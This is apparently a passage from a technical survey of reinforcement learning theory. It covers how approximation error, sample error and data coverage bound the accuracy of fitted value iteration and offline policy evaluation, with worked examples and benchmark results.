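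Fitted value iteration starts from V*, and the regression in round k is ε too low at state k and ε too high at state k+1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these errors accumulate until the estimates are about −0.1 at state k and 0.1 at state k+1. Staying at k+1 gives a reward of −0.18 plus a discounted estimate of 0.09, for a total of −0.09. Moving to k gives no reward and a discounted estimate of −0.09, so the two actions tie. A greedy policy may break the tie by staying at k+1 forever, which gives a total discounted loss of 1.8, or 180 times ε.

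Scherrer and Lesner choose these errors by hand rather than deriving them from a regression. Their example proves that no smaller multiplier holds for value iteration with arbitrary errors, but it does not show that least squares would produce errors that move up the chain one state per round.

The example also leaves room for methods that use the same estimates differently. Each round produces a greedy policy, and FVI normally discards all but the last. Scherrer and Lesner instead follow the last policy for one step, the one before it for the next step, and so on back through m policies, and then start the loop again. After K rounds, this periodic policy loses at most

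2/(1−γᵐ) · [ (γ−γᴷ)/(1−γ) · ε + γᴷ‖V* − V₀‖∞ ].

With m = 1 and many rounds, this is the old bound. If the loop contains all K policies, the multiplier on ε approaches 2γ/(1−γ).

| Policies in the loop | Multiplier for γ = 0.9 | Multiplier for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 19,800 |
| 10 | 28 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 18 | 310 |
| All | 18 | 198 |

The improvement comes from matching the policy to the value estimate. K rounds of one-step lookahead approximate the value of following the greedy policies in this order, but they can poorly approximate the value of following the latest policy forever. In the chain, the latest policy stays at state k+1, but the previous one moves on from there, so even a loop over these two policies incurs the 0.18 only once.

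One of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) therefore comes from running a single fixed policy. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an earlier note on the same idea, describes finding a near-optimal periodic policy as no harder than approximating the value of one given policy. With linear features, using a periodic policy instead only requires storing d weights per round.

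### The number of features

In these bounds, ε is the error of the fitted function. The class may contain a function that is accurate to within ε everywhere, but finding a good one can still be hard for the learner, even when the process ends after a single action.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a problem with k actions, each with a fixed reward and d known features. Some linear function of the features matches every reward to within ε. The learner may query any action and sees its exact reward. It must then name an action whose reward is within δ of the best.

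If ε is zero, d well-chosen queries determine the weights and hence the best action. For positive ε, Lattimore and colleagues adapt an argument from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*:

1. A space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors at exact right angles, but for exponentially many at nearly right angles. If d is at least 8 log(k)/ε², there are k vectors of length 1 whose inner products with one another lie between −ε and ε. Each action gets one of them as its features.
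2. Suppose action i pays 1 and all others pay 0. Using the features of action i as the weights predicts exactly 1 for action i and a number between −ε and ε for every other action. The features are thus accurate to within ε.
3. The same holds whichever action pays 1, so the features give no hint about where to look. The learner has to try the actions one by one, which takes (k+1)/2 queries on average.

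For a million actions and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough for this construction. The learner would need about 11,000 queries if the rewards were exactly linear, but it needs half a million when they are linear only to within 0.1.

Du and colleagues apply the idea to a binary tree of depth H, similar to Chen and Jiang's, in which a single state at the last level has reward 1. Nearly orthogonal features approximate every policy's action values with error of order √(H/d). Any algorithm needs a number of trajectories exponential in H, even if it knows all the transitions. Random vectors in many dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal, so almost any choice of features makes this tree hard.

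An MDP that is nearly linear can be just as hard if "nearly" means that the features predict each transition probability to within that error. When there are many possible next states, small errors in each probability can add up to a completely different distribution. Du and colleagues point out that polynomial bounds exist if the next-state distribution is close to linear in total variation, which adds up the errors over all next states.

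A learner that accepts a larger loss can avoid the exponential search. Least squares predicts any action's reward as a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Each observed reward is within ε of the linear function, so the misfit shifts the prediction by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem on experimental design implies that well-chosen queries keep this sum at or below √d for every action at once. The best design can need as many as d(d+1)/2 different actions, but Lattimore and colleagues show that 4d log log d + 16 are enough to keep the sum below √(2d). Picking the action with the highest prediction then loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

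They also prove that, for some features, a guaranteed loss below δ requires at least

½ exp( (d−1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

queries. For 1,000 features, the two results compare as follows.

| Tolerated loss | Queries needed for the hardest features |
|---|---|
| 2ε | at least 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 3ε | at least 530,000 |
| 5ε | at least 74 |
| 92ε | at most 7,750 |

In both bounds, the difficulty changes at a loss of order ε√d, but the constants leave a wide gap between 5ε and 92ε. With 20 features, the lower bound is less than one query even for a loss of 2ε, so it doesn't rule anything out. The upper bound guarantees a loss of about 15ε after 104 queries.

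Ordinary regression with n random inputs, by contrast, has an average squared error of order d/n + ε², where d does not multiply the second term. This average is over the distribution that produced the data, but a learner looking for the best action needs an accurate prediction for that action, which may be rare in the data. In the example with a million actions, predicting zero everywhere has an average squared error of one in a million but does not help the learner find the rewarding action.

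The error caused by misspecification also depends on the features. For a given set of features, Lattimore and colleagues define λ as the largest possible ratio of a linear function's maximum magnitude over all actions to its maximum magnitude over the queried actions, with the q queries chosen to minimize this ratio. The smallest error that q queries can guarantee at every action lies between about ε(1+λ) and ε(1+2λ). If the features interpolate between d anchor actions, every linear function reaches its maximum magnitude at an anchor. Querying the anchors therefore gives λ = 1 and an error of at most about 3ε, however large d is. The same interpolation property makes FVI stable with averagers.

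When rewards are noisy and the learner earns them while it learns, sample error comes back. Over n rounds, the average loss per round is at most of order

√(d log(nk)/n) + ε√d log n.

More rounds reduce the first term but not the second. The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors when k is comparable to n.

For problems with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues assume a simulator and features that approximate every policy's action values to within ε. Approximate policy iteration then returns a policy with a loss on the order of ε√d/(1−γ)², using about d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples. Ignoring constants, the loss is 4.5 with two billion samples when d = 20, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The bound has no concentrability coefficient because the learner chooses its own queries to the simulator.

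Van Roy and Dong also responded to the lower bound in 2019. According to Lattimore and colleagues, they proved a variation of the positive result and connected the problem to the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations it takes before the values of functions in a class can be predicted at new inputs. Du and colleagues accept that both responses show their bound has the right dependence on ε and d. When rewards are of order 1, features are thus useful if ε is small compared with 1/√d, so their quality cannot be judged from ε alone.

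### Partial coverage

With a fixed log, the learner cannot choose its queries. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Golowich and Moitra, studies H-step problems with linear features where the log covers only one comparison policy. Coverage is linear, as in C_lin, so it depends on the policy only through its average feature vector at each step. The learner's goal is to do at least about as well as this policy.

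Let b be the inherent Bellman error in the maximum norm, for functions with values up to 1. Golowich and Moitra give an algorithm whose loss relative to the comparison policy is at most

coverage × polynomial in d and H × ( √b + 1/√n ),

and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two features, two steps and four actions. If the other factors are 1, a gap of 0.0001 becomes a loss of 0.01. Reducing that loss tenfold requires features that are a hundred times as accurate. The square root also changes how much data is worth collecting. The two terms are equal at 10,000 records, while with b in place of √b they would be equal at 100 million.

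The full theorem multiplies √b by d^(3/2), powers of H and a logarithm, which are larger than 1 in practice. With 20 features, d^(3/2) is about 89. The theorem applies only if b is below a small constant divided by d³H².

### How a tiny change in features flips an action

A simplified version of their lower bound shows where the square root comes from. In the last step the process is in state x or state x′, and the log does not reveal which one follows the first step. Each state has two actions with these features, for b = 0.0001:

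| State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0.99995) | (−1, 1.00005) |
| x′ | (1, 1.00005) | (−1, 0.99995) |

The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights (1, 1) or (−1, 1). Only the second feature is nonzero in the records, so they determine its weight but not the sign of the first feature's weight. The comparison policy picks an action at random, so the first feature averages to zero and the policy's expected reward is 1.

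A greedy learner that uses only the known weight picks action 1 in x and action 0 in x′. If the next state is x and the unknown weight is 1, the learner earns 0.00005 instead of 1. The features of the two states differ by only 0.0001, but the greedy actions have opposite first features.

Inherent Bellman error concerns the maximum over actions, so a small one does not prevent this. With the learner's weights of 0 and 1, the maximum is 1.00005 in both states. But the maximizing action changes abruptly, and so does its value under any other weights. The value of a greedy policy can therefore be far from linear in the previous step's features, even when b is tiny. If b is exactly zero, every linear greedy policy has linear action values.

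Golowich and Moitra solve the problem with perturbed linear policies. Before each choice, such a policy draws weights from a normal distribution centered on the estimated weights, with standard deviation σ, and then acts greedily. With σ = 0.01, it picks action 0 with probability 49.8% in x and 50.2% in x′. Its average features barely differ between the two states, and it loses at most 0.004 in the example, instead of nearly 1.

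More noise makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the features, but it also worsens the actions where the known weights matter. Up to factors of d and H, the loss from feature errors is b/σ and the loss from worse actions is σ. Ignoring those factors, the two losses are equal at σ = 0.01 when b = 0.0001.

| Noise σ | Cost of sensitivity to the features | Cost of random choices |
|---|---|---|
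| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The best choice is σ = √b, which makes both costs √b.

The algorithm alternates between a critic and an actor. The critic finds the lowest value of the current policy consistent with the log, which guards against overrating actions the log does not cover. The actor sums the critic's weight vectors from all earlier rounds and uses the sum, plus noise, for the next policy. The algorithm then outputs one of these policies at random. It runs in polynomial time, and for b = 0 it gave the first guarantee for linear Bellman complete features under this kind of coverage. The lower bound of Liu and colleagues for partial coverage does not contradict this, since a Bellman complete class need not consist of all linear functions of a few features.

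### Why no algorithm avoids the square root

In the simplified example, choosing at random is almost optimal. The full lower bound adds a chain of 1/√b state pairs, or 100 for b = 0.0001. The second feature's effect on the reward grows along the chain, from almost zero at the start to order √b, or about 0.01, at the end.

A learner now has three ways to lose about √b:

- If its choices lean toward one sign of the first feature on average, the unknown weight may have the opposite sign.
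- If it still chooses at random near the end of the chain, it gives up the known reward from the second feature.
- If it moves from random choices at the start to greedy ones at the end, its probabilities must change by a total of order 1 over 100 pairs, or about 0.01 per pair. Neighboring pairs differ by only b in their features, and the log does not reveal which of them the process will reach. The transitions can therefore favor whichever neighbor makes the change costly.

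The logged data have the same distribution in every version of the problem, so unlimited data would not remove this loss. The proof also differs from those of the exponential sample bounds under exact realizability. The examples in those proofs have b of order 1, so they cannot be used to distinguish b from √b.

With full coverage, the loss of value iteration is at most b times a polynomial in d and H. In the example, the learner could determine the first feature's weight from a log that covered it, then choose the better action. Online learners, which collect their own data, also achieve linear scaling in b under low inherent Bellman error. Here, they could try both actions and observe the rewards. The square root therefore comes from having to rely on a log with incomplete coverage.

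The comparison policy in the lower bound is not optimal. In the simplified example, the optimal policy exploits the first feature and earns about 2, but the log does not cover that policy. Golowich and Moitra left open whether the loss would again be proportional to b if the log covered the optimal policy. If so, the square root would arise only when the learner competes with a suboptimal policy that the log covers.

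## Simulations in which the true value function is known

The bounds and counterexamples so far describe worst cases, and the error on a particular problem may be far smaller. If a problem is small enough to solve exactly, one can measure the error directly. One can also remove sample error by computing every expectation exactly, which is impossible with real data. A simulation can therefore refute a general claim, but its results hold only for the problem, features and noise that the experimenter chose.

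### Replacing a worn product

Munos and Szepesvári tested FVI on a continuous-state problem similar to the engine example. The state x is a product's accumulated use, such as the odometer reading of a car. Each period, the owner either keeps the product and pays 4x for maintenance or replaces it for 30. Use then grows by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 2. With γ = 0.6, the best policy is to replace the product once x exceeds 4.87. V* has an explicit formula. It falls from −18.7 for a new product to −48.7 at the threshold and is flat beyond it.

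The features are the powers of x up to some degree, so a polynomial of degree 10 has 11 features. For degrees up to 50, Munos and Szepesvári ran 20 rounds of FVI on states drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. They measured the largest error of the final value function at any state, averaged over 100 runs. They did this for three sample sizes: 100 states with 10 simulated next states per action, 100 states with 100 next states, and 1,000 states with 10 next states.

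The error falls and then rises as the degree increases. They attribute the fall to shrinking approximation error and the rise to overfitting, in line with the two terms of their bound. With more samples, the rise is smaller.

These errors appear only as curves, but the exact solution lets us estimate roughly where the turn should come. V* has a kink at the replacement threshold, where its slope jumps from −4 to 0. Polynomials approximate kinks slowly, so the largest error of the best polynomial falls only in inverse proportion to the degree. The noise in the targets comes from sampling the discounted next value, which has a standard deviation of up to 5.6 for a single draw and up to 1.8 for an average of 10 draws. The formula for linear regression at fixed inputs then gives the sample error of one round.

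| Degree | Largest error of the best polynomial | Sample error, 100 states and 10 draws | Sample error, ten times the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 0.40 |

Sample error overtakes approximation error between degrees 4 and 10 with the smallest batch, and between degrees 10 and 20 with ten times as many samples. The exact crossing points mean little because the table compares a maximum error with an average error, but the shift to higher degrees is consistent with the weaker overfitting in the simulation.

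New states and more draws at the old states have the same effect in this formula, but they solve different problems in FVI. A polynomial of degree 50 can swing widely between 100 sampled states, and new states help constrain it there. More draws reduce the upward bias of the targets. At the replacement threshold, the two actions are equally good, but only the simulated value of replacing is noisy, because V* is constant across the states that keeping can lead to. If the current estimate is V*, the larger of the two simulated values is on average 0.7 too high with 10 draws and 0.2 too high with 100.

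Munos and Szepesvári plotted the error of the value function instead of the policy's loss because the loss converged too fast to be interesting. The best policy in this problem is a single threshold, so a value function with visible errors can still lead to nearly optimal decisions.

They also tested the effect of reusing one batch of samples in every round. They fitted polynomials of degree 5 for 10 rounds and repeated this 50 times. One version drew 100 new states in each round, with 10 draws per action at each state. The other kept the same 100 states throughout, with 100 draws per action at each state, so both used 10,000 draws per action in total. Reuse barely changed the average error at each state but clearly reduced its variance. In both versions the fit was worst at the kink and near the ends of the range.

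The low discount factor helps explain why reusing samples worked better. An error made five rounds before the last is weighted by only 0.6⁵, or 8%, in the final estimate, so the version with new batches used half its samples on regressions that had little effect on the result. With a discount factor near 1, early rounds would matter more, but the samples would also have to be divided among many more rounds.

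### Removing one source of error at a time

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Fu, Kumar and colleagues separated approximation error from sample error by replacing parts of fitted Q-iteration with exact calculations. They used eight problems with finitely many states, including gridworlds, a discretized pendulum and a random graph with 256 states, so that they could compute Q* exactly. They approximated the value function with two-layer neural networks of 4 to 256 units per layer. These networks are nonlinear, so the theorems for linear features don't apply directly.

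They compared three versions of the algorithm:

- Exact-FQI computes every target exactly and fits it at all state-action pairs, so it has no sample error.
- Sampled-FQI draws new state-action pairs and next states in each round.
- Replay-FQI also keeps the records from earlier rounds and samples from them, as deep Q-learning does.

For each network size, Fu and colleagues measured how far Q* was from its best fit in the class and from the function that Exact-FQI reached. With small networks, Exact-FQI often ended much further from Q* than the best fit did. Exact-FQI does not use sampling, so sampling error cannot explain this gap. They suspect the same cause as for the engine's constant class: the class has to fit the intermediate targets as well as Q*. The gap was mostly absent with large networks.

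Only 0.9% of the runs with function approximation diverged. An appendix to the paper argues that with linear features, divergence is impossible as long as every state-action pair has positive weight in the regression. The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy contradicts this, since it gives both states equal weight and diverges for γ above 5/6. The argument assumes that the regression error stays below a fixed limit in every round, but in that example the error grows with the estimates. The low divergence rate is therefore an empirical finding about these problems and networks, and no theorem supports it.

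Fu and colleagues studied sample error by recording the sequence of value functions from one training run and repeating each regression with different amounts of data. This kept the targets comparable across sample sizes. More samples lowered the error and, in full training runs, raised returns. Data stored from earlier policies gave the lowest error, even when the error was measured on the current policy's distribution, because the benefit of more and broader data outweighed the mismatch between the two distributions.

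Too many gradient steps per sample led to overfitting. Stopping each regression at the best step, chosen using the exact answer, raised returns modestly. Large networks performed better than small ones despite overfitting. In these problems, approximation error therefore did more harm than sample error, and the benefit of a larger function class usually outweighed the added sample error.

The best distribution for the regression depended on whether there was sample error. In Exact-FQI, the highest returns came from distributions that spread weight over many state-action pairs. The next table shows some results for Replay-FQI, with returns given as fractions of the best policy's return. Prioritized replay draws records with large one-step errors more often.

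| Weighting in the regression | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over all pairs | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Occupancy of the best policy | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Occupancy of the current policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that broad distributions work better than the current policy's distribution. Their exact experiments support this, but here uniform weighting hardly helped, and with the smaller network the current policy's distribution gave the highest return of any method. Each figure averages five random seeds, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

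Other research on deep networks confirmed some of these findings and complicated others. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who worked at about the same time, also found unbounded divergence to be rare in experiments on Atari games. But according to Rawat, their value estimates temporarily jumped by more than 10% in most runs, and more often with larger networks. Kumar and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on their own targets gradually lose the ability to represent new information. The class of functions a large network can represent may therefore become small during training, and its approximation error may grow. This cannot happen to a linear class, because its features are fixed. Prioritized replay also looks less useful than it did in 2019, since Fedus and colleagues found in 2020 that uniform sampling works as well or better when the store of records is large enough.

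These experiments measured errors at state-action pairs that the data covered. Rawat uses the engine example to show what can happen when the data omit a pair. The task is to evaluate the best policy, and the data contain every pair except replacing a high-mileage engine. If the estimate for this missing pair is 10 too high, the other three estimates can satisfy their Bellman equations exactly and still be too high by 7.4 to 9.0. Every pair has its own feature, so there is no approximation error, and more records of the same three pairs would not correct the estimates. Exact-FQI avoids this failure because it fits all pairs.

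### Reweighting with exact and estimated ratios

van der Laan and Kallus tested weighted FQE on two finite problems where they could calculate the occupancy ratios exactly. One adapts Baird's hub-and-spokes example, with zero rewards, so that any nonzero value is an error. The policy under evaluation always moves to the hub, and the logging policy does so with some probability κ. Results are averages over 100 datasets. As κ falls, ordinary FQE converges slowly or diverges, while weighted FQE continues to reduce the error quickly.

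The other problem is a family of random MDPs with 100 states, four actions and five possible next states per action. The five features express Qπ exactly but are not Bellman complete. Ordinary FQE diverges at high discount factors, while weighted FQE does not. This confirms the diagnosis of the instability, but the simulations use exact ratios, so they don't test how weighted FQE performs when the ratios must be estimated.

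A third test evaluates a policy for balancing a pole on a cart, where the process restarts after each failure. Each of 50 datasets contains 25,000 records from a somewhat different policy, and γ and β are both 0.98. The fitted value function uses 64 random features. Van der Laan and Kallus solved directly for the limit of the iteration, so the test measures only how accurate the limit is, not whether the iteration converges to it. They determined the true return from many simulated trajectories.

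Weighting reduced the average error of the estimated return from 6.0 to 5.1, or by 14%, in a problem where no return can exceed 150. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.6 to 1.1, and the weighted estimate was better in 44 of the 50 datasets.

Weighting reduced the effective sample size in the median dataset from 25,000 records to the equivalent of about 19,000 equally weighted ones. If the original error had been pure sample error, this loss should have increased it by about 15%. The error fell, so weighting probably reduced the part that comes from imperfect features, as the theory predicts. The experiment covers one β and one sample size, which is not enough to find the best compromise between a strong contraction and even weights.

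### Torque functions for a pendulum

Lin and colleagues tested FQI with function-valued actions on a pendulum. At the start of each interval, the policy chooses a torque for every moment of that interval. They compared these policies with ones that keep the torque constant throughout each interval. They trained both kinds of policy on 20 datasets at each of five sample sizes, with γ = 0.95. The pendulum has no exact solution, so they estimated the value of each policy from 1,000 simulated trajectories. The values below lie on a scale from 0 to 1.

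| Records | Neural network, torque function | Neural network, constant torque | Kernel regression, torque function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.587 | 0.531 | 0.710 |
| 4,000 | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.695 |
| 8,000 | 0.605 | 0.535 | 0.682 |
| 16,000 | 0.657 | 0.559 | 0.658 |
| 32,000 | 0.702 | 0.560 | 0.645 |

With neural networks, the advantage of torque functions grows from 0.056 to 0.141. Constant torques are a special case of torque functions, so allowing only constants can raise the approximation error of the policy class. That may not explain the whole difference, because with 8,000 records and the weakest smoothness penalty, only 7 of the 20 torque-function policies varied the torque within an interval.

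For the neural network with torque functions, the four doublings of the data gave improvements of 0.006, 0.012, 0.052 and 0.045. This pattern does not match the shape of the bounds. If the loss fell as a fixed power of n, each doubling would help less than the one before.

Kernel regression got worse each time the sample size doubled. Lin and colleagues also increased its number of features, from 512 to 3,584, but more slowly than the sample size, so √(d/n) fell from 0.51 to 0.33. For a single regression, this predicts a smaller sample error. Coverage is the more likely cause. They measured the mean squared difference between the last two fitted value functions, both at the policy's actions and at the logged ones. The two differences stayed about equal for the neural network, but for kernel regression the ratio of the first to the second rose overall with the sample size, so the fit became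 relatively less stable at the policy's actions. Because the number of features and the sample size changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### The shape and the size of the bounds

The bounds predict that the error falls with more data, rises with more features once the function class is rich enough, and never drops below a minimum set by the class. The replacement problem shows the first two effects. The clearest evidence for a minimum comes from Exact-FQI, where small networks still had a large error without any sampling.

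*The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) tests a bound on approximation error alone, using features derived from how a random policy moves through an environment. In a small gridworld called Four-Rooms, it approximates four reward functions with a limited number of these features and solves each resulting problem by value iteration. For all four, the bound stays above the actual error, and the gap between them narrows as the number of features grows. Rewards that vary smoothly across the rooms give much smaller errors than noisy ones.

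How quickly error falls with the number of states, n, is harder to check. Ten times as many states should reduce sample error to 56% of its former size at Munos and Szepesvári's n^(−1/4) rate, and to 32% at the n^(−1/2) rate of ordinary regression. Munos and Szepesvári's simulation uses only two values of n, and its error also includes approximation error and the upward bias of the targets, so its results are not enough to distinguish between the two rates.

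The bounds are far larger than the observed errors. In the replacement problem, rewards reach 40 in absolute value, so Vmax is 100. To guarantee a sample error below 1 in a single round with 95% probability, Lemma 1 of Munos and Szepesvári requires more than 3 × 10¹⁴ states. It also requires more than 800,000 draws per action, even for a batch of 100 states. Their simulation used at most 1,000 states and 100 draws. Guaranteeing an error of at most 20 would still require about two billion states, and that guarantee would be nearly useless because V* varies by only 30 over all states.

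The formula for ordinary regression gives a very different figure. With a polynomial of degree 10 and 10 draws per action, the sample error is 1 for a batch of about 35 states. Part of the difference arises because the lemma allows for noise as large as Vmax, whereas the actual standard deviation is at most 1.8. Using 100 instead of 1.8 in the regression formula would raise the batch size from 35 states to 110,000. The slower rate and the constants in the proof account for the rest.

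This also limits the use of the bounds for choosing the number of features. At degree 10, the best polynomial is off by about 0.3. The regression formula with the actual noise predicts that sample error drops below this level at about 390 states. That number rises to 1.2 million if Vmax is used as the noise scale, and to about 10¹¹ if the n^(−1/4) rate is used as well. Someone who relied on the last figure would choose a much lower degree than the data could support.

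## Benchmark tests, and estimating the two errors from data

In most applications nobody can compute the true value function, and the features often come from a trained neural network. On a benchmark, researchers can run the policy many times in a simulator and compare the average return with the estimate. This comparison shows the total error, but not how much of it comes from the features, the finite batch or poor coverage. When researchers have only a fixed batch and no simulator, even the total error is hard to measure.

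### Features from trained networks

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested linear FQE under conditions that should favor it. They trained a policy and a value network online on each of six standard control tasks, then used FQE to evaluate the final policy, with the value network's last hidden layer as features. The network's value estimate is linear in that layer, so a linear function of these features should closely approximate the policy's values.

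Every batch contained one million records from the policy being evaluated. Wang and colleagues added up to two million records of random behavior, or one million from one of four weaker policies. They used a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and reported results for the best of five penalty strengths. A practitioner could not choose the penalty this way, because doing so requires knowing the true values.

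Adding data generally made the estimates worse. The table shows the root mean squared error of LSTD for two simulated walking robots, averaged over five runs.

| Robot | Average true value | Policy's own data | Plus 0.5 million random records | Plus 1 million | Plus 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

FQE could fail much more severely with data from weaker policies, where its error sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy. In 19 of the 24, it was larger than the average difference in value between the two policies, so the estimate was too inaccurate to rank the policies.

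Repeated regression probably causes this. A lack of relevant data does not explain it, since at least a third of every batch came from the policy itself. The concentrability coefficient was therefore about 3 at most, which would multiply errors by only √3 if the class were Bellman complete. Wang and colleagues prove that each round of FQE multiplies the error in the weights and the noise from earlier rounds by γL, where L is the matrix from a ridge regression of the next features on the current ones. If γL enlarges errors in some direction from round to round, they grow exponentially, as in the lower bounds for linear features without completeness.

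The features may also be part of the cause. The network was trained on states that its own policies visited, so its last layer may represent values less accurately in states that only random behavior reaches. Adding random records gives those states more weight in the regression. The experiment does not separate the effect of this misfit from that of the amplification.

### Features trained to be complete

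Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, trained the features for the task instead. A linear class is complete for a policy π if both the expected next features and the reward are linear in the current features:

γE[φ(s′,π(s′))] = Mφ(s,a) and r(s,a) = ρ·φ(s,a),

for some matrix M and vector ρ. Applying Tπ to w·φ then gives (ρ + Mᵀw)·φ, which is again in the class. Chang and colleagues trained a network whose outputs φ satisfy these equations as closely as possible on the data. A second term in the training objective rewards features that vary in all directions, so that the batch covers each direction well.

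They tested the method on four control tasks with camera images as input, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Each batch had 100,000 records from a policy that performed about a quarter as well as the one under evaluation. Linear FQE was more accurate with the method's features than with features from CURL and SPR, two general methods for learning from images. With CURL and SPR features, the error sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The method was about as accurate as FQE with a neural network, and more accurate than the other evaluation methods tested. It was more accurate than all of them, including FQE, at estimating values along the whole trajectory instead of only at the start.

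When Chang and colleagues added 100,000 records from the policy itself, the CURL and SPR features still led to exponential growth, so poor coverage was not the only problem. Removing the coverage term from the objective made the estimates worse on one task, and removing the completeness term made them worse on another.

In their error bound, the approximation error is the inherent Bellman error times 4√C/(1−γ)², and the sample error falls as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and grows in proportion to d. The constants are again too large for practical use. With 100,000 records and a coverage factor of 1, the sample term exceeds the largest possible value even for a single feature.

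### Why a low held-out loss can mislead

In ordinary regression, one can compare fitted functions by their squared error on held-out data. The obvious equivalent for a value function f is the squared temporal-difference (TD) loss. This is the average of (f(s,a) − y)² over held-out records, where y = r + γf(s′,π(s′)) is the target computed from f itself. To see what it measures, write

f − y = (f − Tπf) + (Tπf − y).

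Given s and a, the first bracket is fixed and the second averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

TD loss = ‖f − Tπf‖² + E[Var(y|s,a)],

where the norm is the data-weighted one. If the reward is fixed given s and a, the variance term is γ² times the variance of the next value. It depends on f, so the TD loss favors functions whose values differ little between the possible next states. For the engine's best policy, with equal weight on the two states, the effect is as follows.

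| Values at low and high mileage | Squared Bellman error | Variance of the target | TD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.34, 4.31 (true) | 0 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 4.89, 4.02 | 0.015 | 0.076 | 0.091 |

The function in the second row has the lowest TD loss of any function on the two states. Choosing by TD loss would therefore give the wrong function even with unlimited held-out data and the true function among the candidates. This problem disappears if rewards and transitions are deterministic.

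Even a correctly measured Bellman error can be misleading about the error in the estimated return. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the estimated return is the average of f − Tπf over the policy's discounted occupancy, divided by 1−γ. In the second row, f − Tπf is −0.12 at low mileage and 0.12 at high mileage. Starting from low mileage, the policy's occupancy is 69% low and 31% high, so the average is −0.046 and the estimated return is 0.46 too low. A held-out loss instead averages the squared errors over the states in the log, which may differ from those the policy visits.

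### Estimating the variance with a second function class

Chen and Jiang describe a correction based on a second function class G. The idea is to regress the targets y on (s,a) within G and use the remaining loss as an estimate of the variance. For any g in G, the average of (g − y)² is ‖g − Tπf‖² plus the same variance as before. Subtracting the smallest such loss from the TD loss therefore leaves

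‖f − Tπf‖² − min ‖g − Tπf‖²,

where the minimum runs over g in G. This equals the squared Bellman error if G contains Tπf. To compare all functions in F, G must contain the Bellman image of every one of them. If G is F itself, that condition is Bellman completeness, so the check relies on the very assumption that is in doubt.

The diagnostic has its own approximation error and sample error. If G is too small, the estimated Bellman error is too low. In the engine example, the constant class gave an estimate of 2.5 in both states. Its Bellman targets are 3.25 and 1.75, so the squared Bellman error is 0.56. If G contains only constants, however, the estimated error is zero, because 2.5 is also the best constant fit to those targets. If G is very rich, it fits some of the noise and the estimated Bellman error is too high, by about σ²/n per feature for a linear G fitted to the same records.

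### What simple checks can attribute

Returns from the policy itself avoid the problem with the TD loss. If some complete trajectories are held out of the fit, the estimated value at each state can be compared with the discounted return that followed. The average squared difference is the squared error of the estimate plus the variance of the returns. This variance is the same for every candidate, so with enough trajectories the comparison ranks candidates correctly on the states visited. However, this method requires running the policy. Returns from another policy's log can be reweighted instead, but the weights can grow exponentially with the horizon.

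Regressing returns on the same features can also help to locate the error, because it shows how well the features can represent the true values. If that fit is good but FQE is poor, the problem lies in the repeated regressions, the coverage or the size of the batch.

A learning curve shows how the error changes as the batch grows. In a single regression, doubling n halves the squared sample error. In the earlier example with 20 features, the squared error is 0.0125 at 2,000 records and 0.0075 at 4,000. The drop of 0.005 is half the squared sample error at 2,000 records, so that sample error is 0.01 and the squared approximation error is the other 0.0025. If the error is measured against noisy returns, their variance is added to both figures. The drop still gives the sample error, but separating the approximation error from the noise requires an estimate of the noise, for example from repeated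 returns from the same state.

For FQE, a flat learning curve is weaker evidence of inadequate features, because a log that never contains a certain action also produces one. The curve may also drop later. In the pendulum test of Lin and colleagues, the neural-network policies barely improved between 2,000 and 8,000 records and then improved much faster. A flat curve therefore shows only that more data of the same kind made little difference over the range tested.

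In ordinary regression, if adding features greatly improves the fit on a large batch, this shows that the old features were inadequate. In FQE, adding features can destroy completeness, so a worse result may come from approximation error or sample error. Repeating the comparison at several batch sizes helps distinguish the two. If the added error shrinks as n grows, it was probably sample error. If it persists, the new class may be less complete, or the logged data may not cover the new feature directions well.

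### Choosing among fitted functions

Practitioners usually have several fitted functions, from different features or training settings, and must pick one. Jiang and Xie point out that this is hard even when there are only two candidates and one is exactly right. Methods that rely on completeness need a helper class containing the Bellman images of both candidates. The tournament that merges states with the same pair of candidate values avoids this requirement. If values lie between 0 and 10 and are rounded to the nearest 0.1, it needs about 10,000 groups, regardless of the number of states.

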